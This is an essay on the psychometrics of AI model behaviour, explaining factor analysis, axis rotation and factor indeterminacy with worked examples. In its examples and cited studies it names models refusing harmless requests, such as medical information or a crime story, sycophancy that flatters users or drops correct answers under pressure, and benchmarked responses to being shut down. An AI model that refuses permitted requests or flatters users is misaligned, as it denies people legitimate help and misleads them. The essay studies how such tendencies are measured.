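# Are the axes used to describe AI model behaviour discovered or imposed?

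## What an axis of behaviour is, and what it would take to discover one

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in behaviour as well as ability. For example, some drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects, and some refuse requests that others fulfil. Researchers describe such differences by giving each model a position on each of a few dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), honesty and refusal. An axis is any dimension of this kind, whether it describes people or models. Calling a dimension an axis implies nothing about what causes the differences. Disposition is a narrower term for a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

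Researchers have not settled whether these axes correspond to anything in the models. Psychologists have faced a similar question about human intelligence and personality since the 1930s, because more than one set of dimensions can fit the same test scores. Researchers now apply the psychologists' main tool, factor analysis, to AI models, and they face the same problem.

The search for axes starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per behaviour. Petrova and Burden (2026) built one in *Pressure Reveals Character*, with 24 models and 37 behaviours, including sycophancy and the response to being shut down. They ran the models through 904 test scenarios, and another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. If models that score high in one column also tend to score high in another, the two columns are positively correlated. The correlation coefficient is 1 when the paired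 scores fall on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they fall on a descending straight line. Thirty-seven columns make 666 pairs, which is too many to interpret one by one, so analysts look for a few axes that would account for most of the correlations.

### Factors and components

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst posits to explain why several scores correlate. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through a small case with four test scores and a single factor f:

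x₁ = .8f + e₁  
x₂ = .6f + e₂  
x₃ = .5f + e₃  
x₄ = .4f + e₄

The numbers .8, .6, .5 and .4 are the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on the factor. Each e is a remainder, the part of a score that is uncorrelated with f and with the other remainders. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. For x₁ and x₂ that is .8 × .6 = .48, and the other five correlations are .40, .32, .30, .24 and .20. The analyst works backwards from the six correlations to find loadings that would produce them. With several factors, each score is the sum of the factors multiplied by their loadings, plus its remainder.

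Not every set of six correlations has such a solution. Here, the correlation of x₁ and x₂ times that of x₃ and x₄ is .48 × .20 = .096. The other two ways of pairing the four scores give .40 × .24 and .32 × .30, which are also .096, because each product contains all four loadings once. If the correlation of x₃ and x₄ were .50 instead of .20, no single factor could reproduce the table. So data can contradict the claim that one factor is enough.

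Johnson ties the model to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things which vary together without influencing each other should share a cause. In the factor model, f accounts for all the correlation among the four scores, so the scores are uncorrelated among individuals with the same value of f.

A principal component resembles a factor, but it is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. Revelle (2025), in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, explains that components are sums of the variables, whereas the factor model treats the variables as sums of the factors. In his six-variable example, one factor with loadings from .9 down to .4 reproduces every correlation exactly. The first component has loadings from .88 down to .50, which imply a correlation of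 .30 between the two variables with the lowest loadings, when the true correlation is .20. The estimate is too high because the component is fitted to all the variance, including the part that each variable shares with no other.

Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the scores, however it is chosen, can serve as the factor. Four scores have only four independent directions of variation, while a factor and four remainders, all uncorrelated, need five. In his example, the best estimate of f from the scores has a variance of only .74. The missing .26 has to come from something unrelated to the scores, so the scores cannot determine it. Two candidates for f can fit equally well and correlate at just .48. Even an analyst who knows the loadings exactly must therefore partly guess where an individual stands on the factor.

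Researchers often go from summarising test scores to claiming a cause for them without noticing. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complains that personality psychologists extracted five principal components from questionnaires and then described them as "biologically based psychological tendencies" with causal powers. A sum of test scores cannot cause those scores. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models and found that the first component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. This component is a strong summary of the scores, but that doesn't establish whether anything inside the models produces the pattern.

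### Four things "real" can mean

Someone who calls sycophancy a real axis may be making only the modest claim that it summarises the data, so that knowing a model's position on it lets one guess many of the model's scores. One can test this by measuring the share of variance the axis explains and how well it predicts scores the analyst held back. Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so the share of variance is informative only when compared with the share from scrambled scores.

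A stronger claim is that the axis recurs. An analyst tests it by repeating the study on new models or new test questions and comparing the loadings. Johnson points out that adding models makes the estimates of the loadings more precise, while adding questions can change what the factor represents. For example, if four tests of mentally rotating objects yield a factor, and a fifth test asks people to find their way around an imagined scene, the new factor may represent rotation or spatial reasoning in general, and there may be no fact that decides between them. Recurrence still matters a good deal. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, find that psychology's unobserved variables plausibly qualify as scientific kinds if the standard is useful classification and successful prediction, but that these variables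 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a psychological kind should be something in a person.

That idea is close to what most people have in mind, that the axis is a common cause, something in the model that produces flattery, caving in under pressure and inflated praise alike. A factor model that fits the correlations does not establish this, because other mechanisms can produce the same correlations. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derive a stricter test. If outside influences reach the scores only through the factor, any intervention must move the scores in proportion to their loadings. With Johnson's numbers, a change that raises x₁ by .40 has to raise x₂ by .30, x₃ by .25 and x₄ by .20. If it raises x₁ but not x₂, the strict common-cause reading is false, however well the factor model fits. They applied the same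 logic to a well-known life-satisfaction questionnaire and data on later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying cause. Passing the test does not prove a common cause, and failing it leaves several possibilities open, including a real common cause plus influences that act directly on single behaviours.

Developers care most about whether they can change a model's position on one axis without changing its position on the others. Correlations across existing models are poor evidence of this. Two behaviours may correlate because companies tend to work on both at once, even if each could be changed separately. Behaviours that don't correlate may still depend on the same internal mechanisms, so that training one disturbs the other. Finding out requires intervening, either through training or by changing the network's internal activity, and measuring the behaviours that should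 stay the same as well as the one that should change.

### Discovered, imposed or built in

On one view, researchers discover axes. The correlations are there to be found, and a few factors may or may not be enough to explain them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, start from a similar hypothesis, that good behaviour in language models is organised around broad traits of the model instead of separate responses to separate tasks. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give a philosophical argument for this view, contending that the factor model makes little sense without realism about factors. An analyst who estimates someone's position on a factor accepts that the estimate could be wrong, and it can be wrong only if there is a true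 position. They contrast this with socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise in salary changes a person's status, not the other way round, so the index need not exist apart from its ingredients. This is a good argument about what users of factor models commit themselves to, but it leaves open whether the commitment is correct in any given case. Borsboom and colleagues themselves insist that a good fit does not show that the factor exists.

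The opposing view is that analysts impose the axes, starting when they choose which behaviours to measure, before any statistics. Petrova and Burden picked their 37 behaviours from recorded AI incidents, from experience with deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and from the safety literature and developers' own reports. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used twelve tendencies named in earlier papers, including sycophancy and excessive refusal, to guide the writing of questionnaire items, and ended with five factors. Different starting lists could have produced different axes. Analysts also disagree about which dimensions are basic. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) treats sycophancy as a mixture of more fundamental traits, while most of the field gives it its own axis. Still, analysts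 can't choose whether two of the behaviours they measure correlate.

The axes of AI behaviour may also be real because developers made them, a possibility that hardly arises for people. If a company rewards honesty as a single trait, for example, training may produce a model in which honesty is a single trait. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and write that the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, covers default behaviour on honesty, factuality, personality and style, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Jagadeesh and colleagues went further and trained a model on fifteen named traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction.

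Training may also fail to create the intended axes. The OpenAI model did better than its comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests, but it was trained on all fifteen traits together, so this result cannot distinguish fifteen new dispositions from one. Training can also create axes that nobody intended. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret their dominant component partly as a readiness to claim inner experience. They suspect that it comes from the later stages of training, but doubt that companies aim for it, because models from the same company score far apart on it (1.42 for GPT-5.4 and −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro).

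These answers can be right about different axes, and a position between the first two deserves more attention than it usually gets: the structure may be real even though no single set of axes is privileged. The distances between towns on a flat map are facts, but a grid tilted away from north–south and east–west records the same distances. With two or more factors, an analyst can likewise turn the axes without any loss of fit, an operation called rotation. There may also be a choice between continuous axes and discrete types. Borsboom and colleagues note that five continuous factors and six discrete types can imply the same averages, variances and correlations, so these statistics alone cannot settle whether people differ by degree or by kind.

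### The choice of rows

So far the rows have been different AI models, but they could instead be personas that one model is asked to play, different prompts, or checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Each choice defines a different population, and an axis present in one may be absent from another.

Psychologists know the problem as the gap between differences among people and changes within one person. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each individual followed a different model, some with one factor and some with more. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals very well, although it was wrong about most of the individuals.

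A questionnaire that measures a trait in humans may not measure it in language models. Questionnaires on neuroticism, for example, contain items that a person prone to negative emotion would endorse and reversed items that such a person would reject. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports that average answers to the two sets correlate at −.82 across humans, as they should, but at +.68 across language models. Models that endorse one set tend to endorse the other too, so on this questionnaire they differ mainly in how readily they agree with items, whatever the items say, and the human axis of neuroticism does not appear.

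Traits that go together in one model's personas can separate in another's. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured how sycophantic thirteen models became when playing characters of differing agreeableness. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was .868 for Llama 3.1 8B and −.475 for GPT-OSS 20B, so an axis running from disagreeable and frank to agreeable and sycophantic would describe Llama's personas well and GPT-OSS's badly. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests that if the instances of one model resemble a family or a slice of a population, each model would need its own norm group, the reference population against which a test scores an individual.

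In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied variation within each of eleven models by changing the sampling settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They asked each model about its intentions and attitudes, then tested its behaviour. Within a single conversation, stated attitudes and behaviour on the honesty task correlated at .67 on average, but at −.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correlation alone can't show whether a lasting state of the model shapes both the answer and the behaviour, or whether the earlier answer influences the behaviour because it is still in the conversation. To separate these explanations, they also compared separate conversations, where implicit bias repeated almost perfectly, honesty partly, and sycophancy not at all. At least on their task, sycophancy looks more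 like a product of the situation than a fixed position of the model, which makes it hard to rank models by it.

Any two scores that both improve across successive releases will correlate, whether or not one disposition links them. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, found that scores on their beneficial traits rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and then GPT-5.5. By comparing checkpoints of a single model, a researcher can see when two behaviours begin to move together and what the model was learning at the time. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend such experiments for tracing the origin of their component. A customer choosing between products needs axes that separate models, while a developer who wants to know what the next round of training will change needs axes that hold within one model.

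## The algebra: one table of correlations, many sets of axes

Turning the axes of a factor model leaves its fit unchanged because the correlations depend only on sums of products of loadings. With several uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two behaviours is the sum of the products of their loadings, one product for each factor. If L is the table of loadings, with one row per behaviour and one column per factor, the same calculation for all pairs at once is the matrix product LL′, where L′ is L with its rows and columns swapped. The model for the whole table of correlations, R, is then

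R = LL′ + U

U contains the variances of the remainders, called unique variances, which add nothing to the correlations between different behaviours.

To rotate the axes, an analyst multiplies L by a matrix T. For the new axes to stay uncorrelated, T must be orthogonal, which means that TT′ = I, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The new loadings are LT, and they imply

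(LT)(LT)′ = LTT′L′ = LL′

T has dropped out, so the old and new loadings reproduce R equally well. Testing more models would not help anyone choose between them, because the ambiguity does not come from sampling error. A rotation of two factors has one free angle, and a rotation of five has ten.

Allowing the factors to correlate adds more freedom. If P is the table of correlations among the factors, the shared part of R becomes LPL′. Replacing L by LM and P by M⁻¹P(M′)⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged because the Ms cancel as the Ts did. The only restriction is that each new factor must have a variance of 1. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) states formally that an analyst can always make the factors uncorrelated and absorb their correlation into the loadings. So a table of correlations between behaviours does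 not determine whether the dispositions behind them are correlated.

### Three exact descriptions of four behaviours

Suppose an evaluator tests many models on four behaviours. Two are kinds of flattery, praising a poor essay (A) and agreeing with a user's mistaken claim (B). The other two are refusals of harmless requests, one for medical information (C) and one for a crime story (D). A and B correlate at .68, as do C and D, and each flattery behaviour correlates with each refusal behaviour at .32. The numbers are invented and free of sampling error. At least three sets of axes reproduce these correlations exactly.

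| Description | Loadings of A and B | Loadings of C and D | Correlation between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated axes | (.8, .2) | (.2, .8) | 0 |
| General tendency plus contrast | (.707, .424) | (.707, −.424) | 0 |
| Two correlated axes | (.825, 0) | (0, .825) | .47 |

With the two uncorrelated axes, A and B correlate at .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68, and A and C at .8 × .2 + .2 × .8 = .32. Turning these axes by 45 degrees gives the general tendency and the contrast, and the same correlations are then calculated as .50 + .18 = .68 and .50 − .18 = .32. With the two correlated axes, A and B correlate at .825 × .825 = .68. A and C have no axis in common, but their axes correlate at .47, so A and C correlate at .825 × .47 × .825 = .32.

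A drawing makes the equivalence easier to see. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone represented each test as an arrow, so that the correlation between two tests is the product of the arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Here A and B share one arrow, C and D share another, both arrows are .825 long, and they stand 62 degrees apart. Without changing the arrows, the evaluator may draw two axes at right angles with the arrows between them, run one axis midway between the arrows, or lay an axis along each arrow.

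The evaluator's report would differ a good deal depending on the axes. With two uncorrelated axes, the evaluator would describe flattery and refusal as independent dispositions and the tests as slightly impure, since each flattery test also picks up a little of the refusal disposition. With the general axis, the evaluator would describe a broad tendency to play safe, which shows up in all four behaviours, and a second axis for whether a model does so by flattering or refusing. A developer who read that version would probably look for one cause and one remedy. With two correlated axes, the evaluator would describe two distinct dispositions that tend to occur together, and the developer would want to know why.

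If the axes are causes, these descriptions also imply different predictions. Suppose training raises a model by one standard deviation on the first axis without changing its position on the other. If the axes are uncorrelated, A and B should rise by .8 and C and D by .2. If the first axis is the general tendency, all four should rise by .71. If the axes are correlated, A and B should rise by .82 and C and D should not change. So the descriptions can't all be right, and the table of correlations can't show which one is.

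Even a single model's profile changes with the axes. For example, a model might be one standard deviation above average on flattery and average on refusal on the two uncorrelated axes. On the correlated axes, it would be .97 above average on flattery and .24 above on refusal. On the remaining pair, it would be .71 above average in playing safe and lean towards flattery by the same amount. Its expected scores on the four tests are identical in each case, but a customer who asked whether it refuses too much could get two different answers, depending on the axes.

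The evaluator can also choose axes that treat flattery and refusal differently. Loadings of (.825, 0) for A and B and (.388, .728) for C and D, on uncorrelated axes, fit exactly as well. On these axes, flattery is basic and refusal is a mixture of flattery and something else. Swapping the two pairs of loadings makes refusal basic instead. Thurstone (1934) made this point about mental tests in *The Vectors of Mind*. He wrote that an analyst could start from either verbal or arithmetical ability as the axis of reference, and that the choice is "statistically arbitrary". He compared it to resolving a force along x, y and z axes, which physicists do for convenience.

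The example is also ambiguous because it is so small. Steiger points out in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s* that with four measures and two factors, the unique variances have no single solution. In the table above, each behaviour has a unique variance of .32. But if A and B have loadings of (.825, 0), C can have (.388, .900) and D (.388, .588), which also gives every correlation exactly. C would then measure almost nothing but the two factors, with a unique variance of .04, while half of D's variance would be unique to it. According to Steiger, this problem almost certainly disappears once (p − m)² is greater than p + m, where p is the number of measures and m the number of factors. Five measures are therefore enough for two factors, although the axes can still be rotated however many measures there are.

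### Choosing the simplest axes

Thurstone proposed simple structure as a rule for picking one rotation. Each measure should load on few factors, and each factor on few measures. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints his 1947 version, which has five criteria. For instance, every measure should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and for any two factors, only a few measures should load on both. He thought these criteria probably made the solution unique, but he had no proof.

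In the flattery and refusal example, only the two correlated axes give every behaviour a zero. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958 and which is still the most popular rotation method, can't produce those axes because it keeps the axes uncorrelated. It maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, so that loadings end up either large or close to zero. For the uncorrelated axes with loadings of .8 and .2, the squared loadings in each column are .64, .64, .04 and .04, with a variance of .09. For the general tendency and the contrast, the squared loadings within each column are all equal, so the variance is 0. Varimax therefore produces the loadings of .8 and .2. An analyst who doesn't rotate will usually get the general tendency and the contrast, because the usual methods first extract the factor that accounts for the most shared variance. Three ordinary software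 settings produce the three descriptions, and a reader who sees only the final loadings might take any of them for a finding about the models.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, recommend oblique rotation, which allows the axes to correlate. They argue that researchers rarely have grounds for assuming independence and lose nothing by dropping the assumption, since an oblique method will return nearly uncorrelated axes if those have the simplest structure. But uncorrelated axes may not have the simplest structure, even when they are the correct ones. If flattery and refusal were independent and the tests were impure, with loadings of .8 and .2, an oblique method would still make the tests look pure and give a correlation of .47 between the axes. The advice is sound for someone who already has reason to expect pure tests.

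Some newer rotation criteria look for zeros by minimising the sum of the absolute loadings. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) cites proofs that this recovers a perfect simple structure, in which each measure loads on at most one factor, whenever one exists. An analyst can also decide in advance which loadings are zero and ask whether the data then determine the rest. This is hard to establish for larger tables, and according to *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025), the best-known sufficient condition for it still dates from 1956.

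In the running example, we can fix the remaining loadings and the correlation of .47 by assuming that the flattery tests have zero loadings on the refusal axis and the refusal tests have zero loadings on the flattery axis. This assumption is partly testable, because it implies that the correlation of A with C times that of B with D equals the correlation of A with D times that of B with C. If B and D correlated at .10 instead of .32, the two pure axes would fail this test. They pass with the actual correlations, but so do the other descriptions in the table, which contain no zeros.

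Steiger remarks that the question of why anyone should expect zeros may have got lost once computers made rotation easy. Part of the answer is that analysts create the zeros by their choice of tests. Two similar tests of flattery and two similar tests of refusal will form two clusters if flattery and refusal differ at all. Suppose the evaluator had instead used two broad tests of playing safe and two forced-choice tests in which the model has to either flatter or refuse. In the same two-dimensional space, the broad tests could lie along the general axis and the forced-choice tests along the contrast. Simple structure would then favour the general tendency and the contrast as axes, although the models had not changed.

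Thurstone's most famous evidence for his rule came from 20 boxes. For each box, he calculated 20 measures from its length, width and height, such as the square of one side or the sum of two squared sides. The factors he first extracted matched none of the three dimensions, but after rotation to simple structure they were easy to recognise as length, width and height. He let the axes correlate because, as Preacher and MacCallum explain, a tall box is also likely to be thick and wide. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* lists this study, with similar ones on balls and cups of coffee, as a case where analysts could check their factors against a known structure. It also notes that each was a single demonstration.

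Thurstone's boxes show that simple structure can recover known dimensions when many of the measures depend on only one or two of them, as he designed his to do. They don't show that length, width and height are the only proper axes, because overall size and two ratios between the sides describe a box just as completely. A set of tests made up of volumes, surface areas and ratios would favour size and the two ratios as axes.

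*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) used boxes to make the opposite case. In this parody, an operations researcher named Tom Swift measures 63 metal boxes on 11 properties, all of which derive from thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift extracts principal components, keeps the axes uncorrelated, and gets three dimensions, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. They account for 90.7% of the variance, but none of the five true dimensions is closely matched by any of them.

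Preacher and MacCallum reply that Armstrong had shown only what happens when an analyst makes poor choices. His rules for generating the boxes required the width to be at least the thickness and the length to be at least the width. When they simulated 10,000 boxes by the same rules, thickness and width correlated at .60, width and length at .37, and thickness and length at .22, so uncorrelated axes were the wrong choice. Many of the properties, such as volume, are also products of the dimensions, while factor analysis assumes they are sums. They are right about the statistics. Armstrong found that keeping four components instead of three recovered thickness, width and length, although density and cost per pound still shared an axis. But his complaint was that Swift, who didn't know the answer, had no reason to prefer the four-component version, and better software wouldn't have changed that.

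Armstrong also noticed that volume and surface area, though distinct properties, correlated at .969 in his boxes, so a researcher might mistake them for one. A very thin box would separate them, because it can have the same surface area as a cube but far less volume. A developer may likewise be able to separate two behaviours that have always gone together in existing models.

Some critics reject simple structure altogether. In *Factor Analysis*, Ertel (2013) discusses a study in which doctors took the blood pressure of 90 men six times in half an hour, recording the pressure during each heartbeat (systolic) and between beats (diastolic). Rotation to simple structure gives a systolic axis and a diastolic axis. The textbook author who published the data considered this the only sensible result. Without rotation, the first axis is the general level of blood pressure and the second is the difference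 between the two kinds of reading. Ertel prefers the unrotated axes because the heart and vessels have one pressure that varies over time, and drugs are meant to improve that pressure as a whole. He attributes the second axis to systolic readings reacting more strongly to outside influences.

Ertel's reasons are good, but they come from physiology, and the correlations are the same whichever axes one draws. He also proposes a general method, Varimin, which does the reverse of varimax and lets each measure load on as many factors as possible. As a rule for every data set, that is as much an assumption as Thurstone's. Anyone defending a general axis of model behaviour likewise needs evidence from outside the correlations, as Ertel has from physiology.

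### When the shape of the data fixes the axes

The scores themselves contain more information than the correlations used so far, and under some conditions that information is enough to fix the axes. Rohe and Zeng apply a theorem by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell to factor analysis. If several variables are independent and their joint distribution stays the same after any rotation, they must be normally distributed (follow a bell curve). So if the factors are independent and not normally distributed, some rotations will change their joint distribution.

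Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. It means that knowing a model's position on one axis gives no information about its position on the other. For example, flattery and refusal might be independent dispositions, with 90% of models at 0 on each and the rest split evenly between 3.16 and −3.16, which makes the variance 1. On a plot, the models form a cross along the two axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, a model at 3.16 on flattery and 0 on refusal is at 2.24 on both the general tendency and the contrast. The new axes are still uncorrelated, but only the original axes are independent, because a model that is extreme on one new axis is nearly always extreme on the other.

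One can measure the difference by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after standardising them. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with heavy tails. In this example it is 10 along each of the original axes and 6.5 along each of the turned ones. Rohe and Zeng show that if one applies varimax to the positions of the individuals, as well as to the loadings, it searches for the axes with the heaviest tails. They prove that, with enough data, it finds the true factors, apart from their order and their signs, on the following conditions:

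- The individuals are independent draws from one population.
- The factors are independent of one another.
- Each factor has a kurtosis above 3.

They also require each factor to have a variance of 1, which only sets the scale. Independent component analysis, a family of methods from signal processing, uses the same theorem.

This gives Thurstone's rule a better justification than simplicity. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable has heavy tails if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. Many zeros are therefore a sign that the axes can be found. Thurstone himself looked in his plots for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the centre, and warned that a round cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". In Rohe and Zeng's example of 300,000 *New York Times* articles containing 102,660 different words, the plots of the principal components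 have clear streaks, and varimax lines them up with the axes.

Tables of AI behaviour meet these conditions much less well, and independence is the biggest worry. If flattery and refusal are distinct dispositions that correlate at .47, a method that assumes independent factors can't recover them. It will return some other pair of axes, with no sign that they are the wrong ones. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), a variant that finds the axes one at a time, relies on the same assumptions of independence and heavy tails. Models also aren't independent draws from one population, since developers release them in families that share training data and methods.

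The amount of data also matters. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sample size sufficient for varimax to find the axes. Part of it grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), so if kurtosis falls from 4 to 3.1, that part grows a hundredfold. It is unclear whether so much data is necessary, but the studies of AI behaviour described earlier had tens of models, and one outlier can dominate a sample that small. For example, if 23 models score the same and one scores differently, the kurtosis is 22. Even with 300,000 articles, Rohe and Zeng had to discard 12 of their first 50 components because a few unusual articles dominated them.

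Heavy tails can also come from the test. If nearly every model gets the lowest possible grade for some dangerous behaviour, the scores will pile up at one end however the underlying disposition is distributed. A researcher whose rows are thousands of personas or prompts has a better chance of using the shape of the data, but not to find axes that separate models.

### Fixed loadings, uncertain positions

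Suppose that all of this has been settled and everyone agrees on the loadings. The positions of individual models on the factor would still be uncertain, as Johnson's example with four test scores showed. Every valid version of his factor is the best estimate from the scores, f̂, plus some variable u that supplies the missing variance and is uncorrelated with all four scores:

f = f̂ + u

If f̂ + u fits, so does f̂ − u. Their correlation is the variance of f̂ minus the variance of u, so the minimum is .74 − .26 = .48.

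Since u can have almost any distribution, the versions may differ in substance. Johnson gives one version in which the ability is spread symmetrically and another in which a small group has an exceptional amount of it, with no matching group at the bottom. Even testing the whole population would not remove the problem.

In the flattery and refusal example, the four scores account for 86% of the variance in the general tendency but only 69% in the contrast. Two valid versions of the general tendency must therefore correlate at .72 or more, while two versions of the contrast could correlate as low as .38. An evaluator could rank models with some confidence on how much they play safe, but should hesitate to rank them on whether they lean towards flattery or refusal.

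John Norton argues that when two theories share a core that accounts for every observation, the parts that differ probably represent nothing real, which would be a reason to ignore u. Johnson replies that u can't be dropped, because f̂ is a weighted sum of the scores and cannot serve as the factor. Someone who only wants to predict scores can still use f̂ and ignore u, but claiming that a common cause exists means accepting a quantity that the scores don't fully determine.

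The practical way to reduce this uncertainty is to add tests. With ten flattery tests that each have a loading of .825 on a single factor, any two versions of the factor would correlate at .91 or more. Defenders of factor analysis have argued that an unlimited supply of tests would remove the uncertainty entirely. Steiger calls this argument circular because it assumes that unwritten tests will measure the same factor. He has a point about unlimited supplies, but an evaluator who writes eight more flattery tests and finds that one factor still fits has reduced the uncertainty by a known amount.

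### Readable factors from random numbers

The example above had no sampling error, but real tables have plenty. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, showed how easily an analyst can find meaning in noise. In their example, 50 employees had supposedly rated their supervisors on 20 traits, such as sincere, humorous and ambitious. A standard analysis, using principal components and rotation, gave nine factors that summarised 71% of the variance. The factors were easy to name, with labels such as reliability, kindness and social leadership. Armstrong and Soelberg could even recall published studies that seemed to support them.

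The ratings were random numbers from a published table. The researchers had attached the trait names before the analysis and ran it only once, so they had not searched for numbers that happened to look convincing. They then surveyed 46 published studies that used factor analysis and found that 30 gave no measure of whether the factors were reliable.

A table with 24 models and 37 behaviours, the size of Petrova and Burden's, is open to the same risk. If the behaviours were unrelated and the scores roughly normal, about 33 of the 666 correlations would still be stronger than .40, positive or negative, by chance. An analyst who looked for clusters among them would probably find some, and a story linking words like "deceptive" and "evasive" is at least as easy to invent as one linking "kind" and "tactful".

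Armstrong and Soelberg suggested writing down the expected factors beforehand, analysing random data of the same size for comparison, and splitting the sample to see whether both halves give the same factors. Preacher and MacCallum recommend parallel analysis, a version of the comparison with random data, for deciding how many factors to keep. It takes only a few lines of code, so any study of model behaviour can include it.

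None of these safeguards solves the problem of rotation. If the evaluator split a large sample of models in half and used varimax on both halves, each half would produce flattery and refusal as uncorrelated axes. Without rotation, each would produce the general tendency instead. In both cases the axes would match because the correlations had replicated and the evaluator had applied the same rule to both halves.

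## Why good fit cannot choose between bifactor, higher-order and correlated axes

An analyst can rotate the axes freely only if every behaviour is allowed to load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst chooses in advance which loadings are zero, then measures how closely the correlations implied by the model match the observed ones. Models with different zeros can fit the data better or worse, so comparing their fit seems to be a way to test one set of axes against another.

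Two popular models of this kind contain a general factor, on which all the measures load in the same direction. In a bifactor model, each measure loads on the general factor and on one narrower group factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the measures only through the narrower factors. Psychologists use both models to study intelligence and mental illness, and some researchers now fit bifactor models to AI benchmark scores.

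The bifactor and higher-order models both reproduce the flattery and refusal correlations exactly. In the bifactor model, all four behaviours load .566 on the general factor. A and B also load .6 on a flattery factor, and C and D load .6 on a refusal factor. A and B therefore correlate at .32 + .36 = .68, while A and C share only the general factor and correlate at .32. The higher-order model keeps the two pure axes, which correlate at .47, and adds a general factor. Each axis loads .686 on that factor, which reproduces their correlation because .686 × .686 = .47.

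These numbers rest on the assumption that the general factor affects flattery and refusal equally. The correlations determine only the product of the two axes' loadings on it. If the loadings were .9 for flattery and .523 for refusal, their product would still be .47, but the general factor would account for 81% of the variance in flattery and only 27% in refusal. The bifactor model has eight loadings and only six correlations to determine them, so the analyst must set some loadings equal to get a single answer.

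The choice of model matters to anyone who thinks factors are causes. *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models* (Yang, Spirtes and colleagues, 2017) treats the bifactor and higher-order models as rival theories of how the mind works. In the higher-order model, a general tendency to play safe can raise a flattery score only by making the AI model more inclined to flatter, whereas in the bifactor model it raises each score directly.

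### Turning one model into the other

Schmid and Leiman's 1957 method converts any higher-order model into a bifactor model. A behaviour's general loading is its loading on its narrow factor times that factor's loading on the general factor. Its group loading is its loading on the narrow factor times the square root of the share of that factor's variance that the general factor leaves unexplained. For A, the general loading is .825 × .686 = .566 and the group loading is .825 × √(1 − .47) = .6, the same as in the bifactor model above.

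A worked example in SAS's *Higher-Order and Hierarchical Factor Models* shows what the conversion assumes. It uses nine of Thurstone's mental tests and a sample of 213. After the conversion, the three verbal tests have general and group loadings of .744 and .515 for sentences, .751 and .520 for vocabulary, and .704 and .487 for sentence completion. The general loading is 1.44 times the group loading in each case, because the general factor reaches all three tests through the same verbal factor. When SAS fits a bifactor model without this proportionality constraint, the ratio varies. Among the reasoning tests, it is .8 for completing letter series and 2.7 for questions about pedigrees.

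Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that higher-order models are the bifactor-type models that obey such constraints. A bifactor model with the same groups therefore always fits the observed correlations at least as well. For Thurstone's nine tests, it estimates 18 loadings, while the higher-order model estimates 12.

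The higher-order model is also a special case of the model with correlated axes. With three narrow factors, the general factor has three loadings to reproduce three correlations, so adding it normally leaves the fit unchanged and tests nothing. *Hierarchically structured factor models* (Petras, 2024) points out that the general factor restricts the model only when there are four or more narrow factors. Four factors have six correlations, which four loadings may fail to reproduce.

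### What fit indices reward

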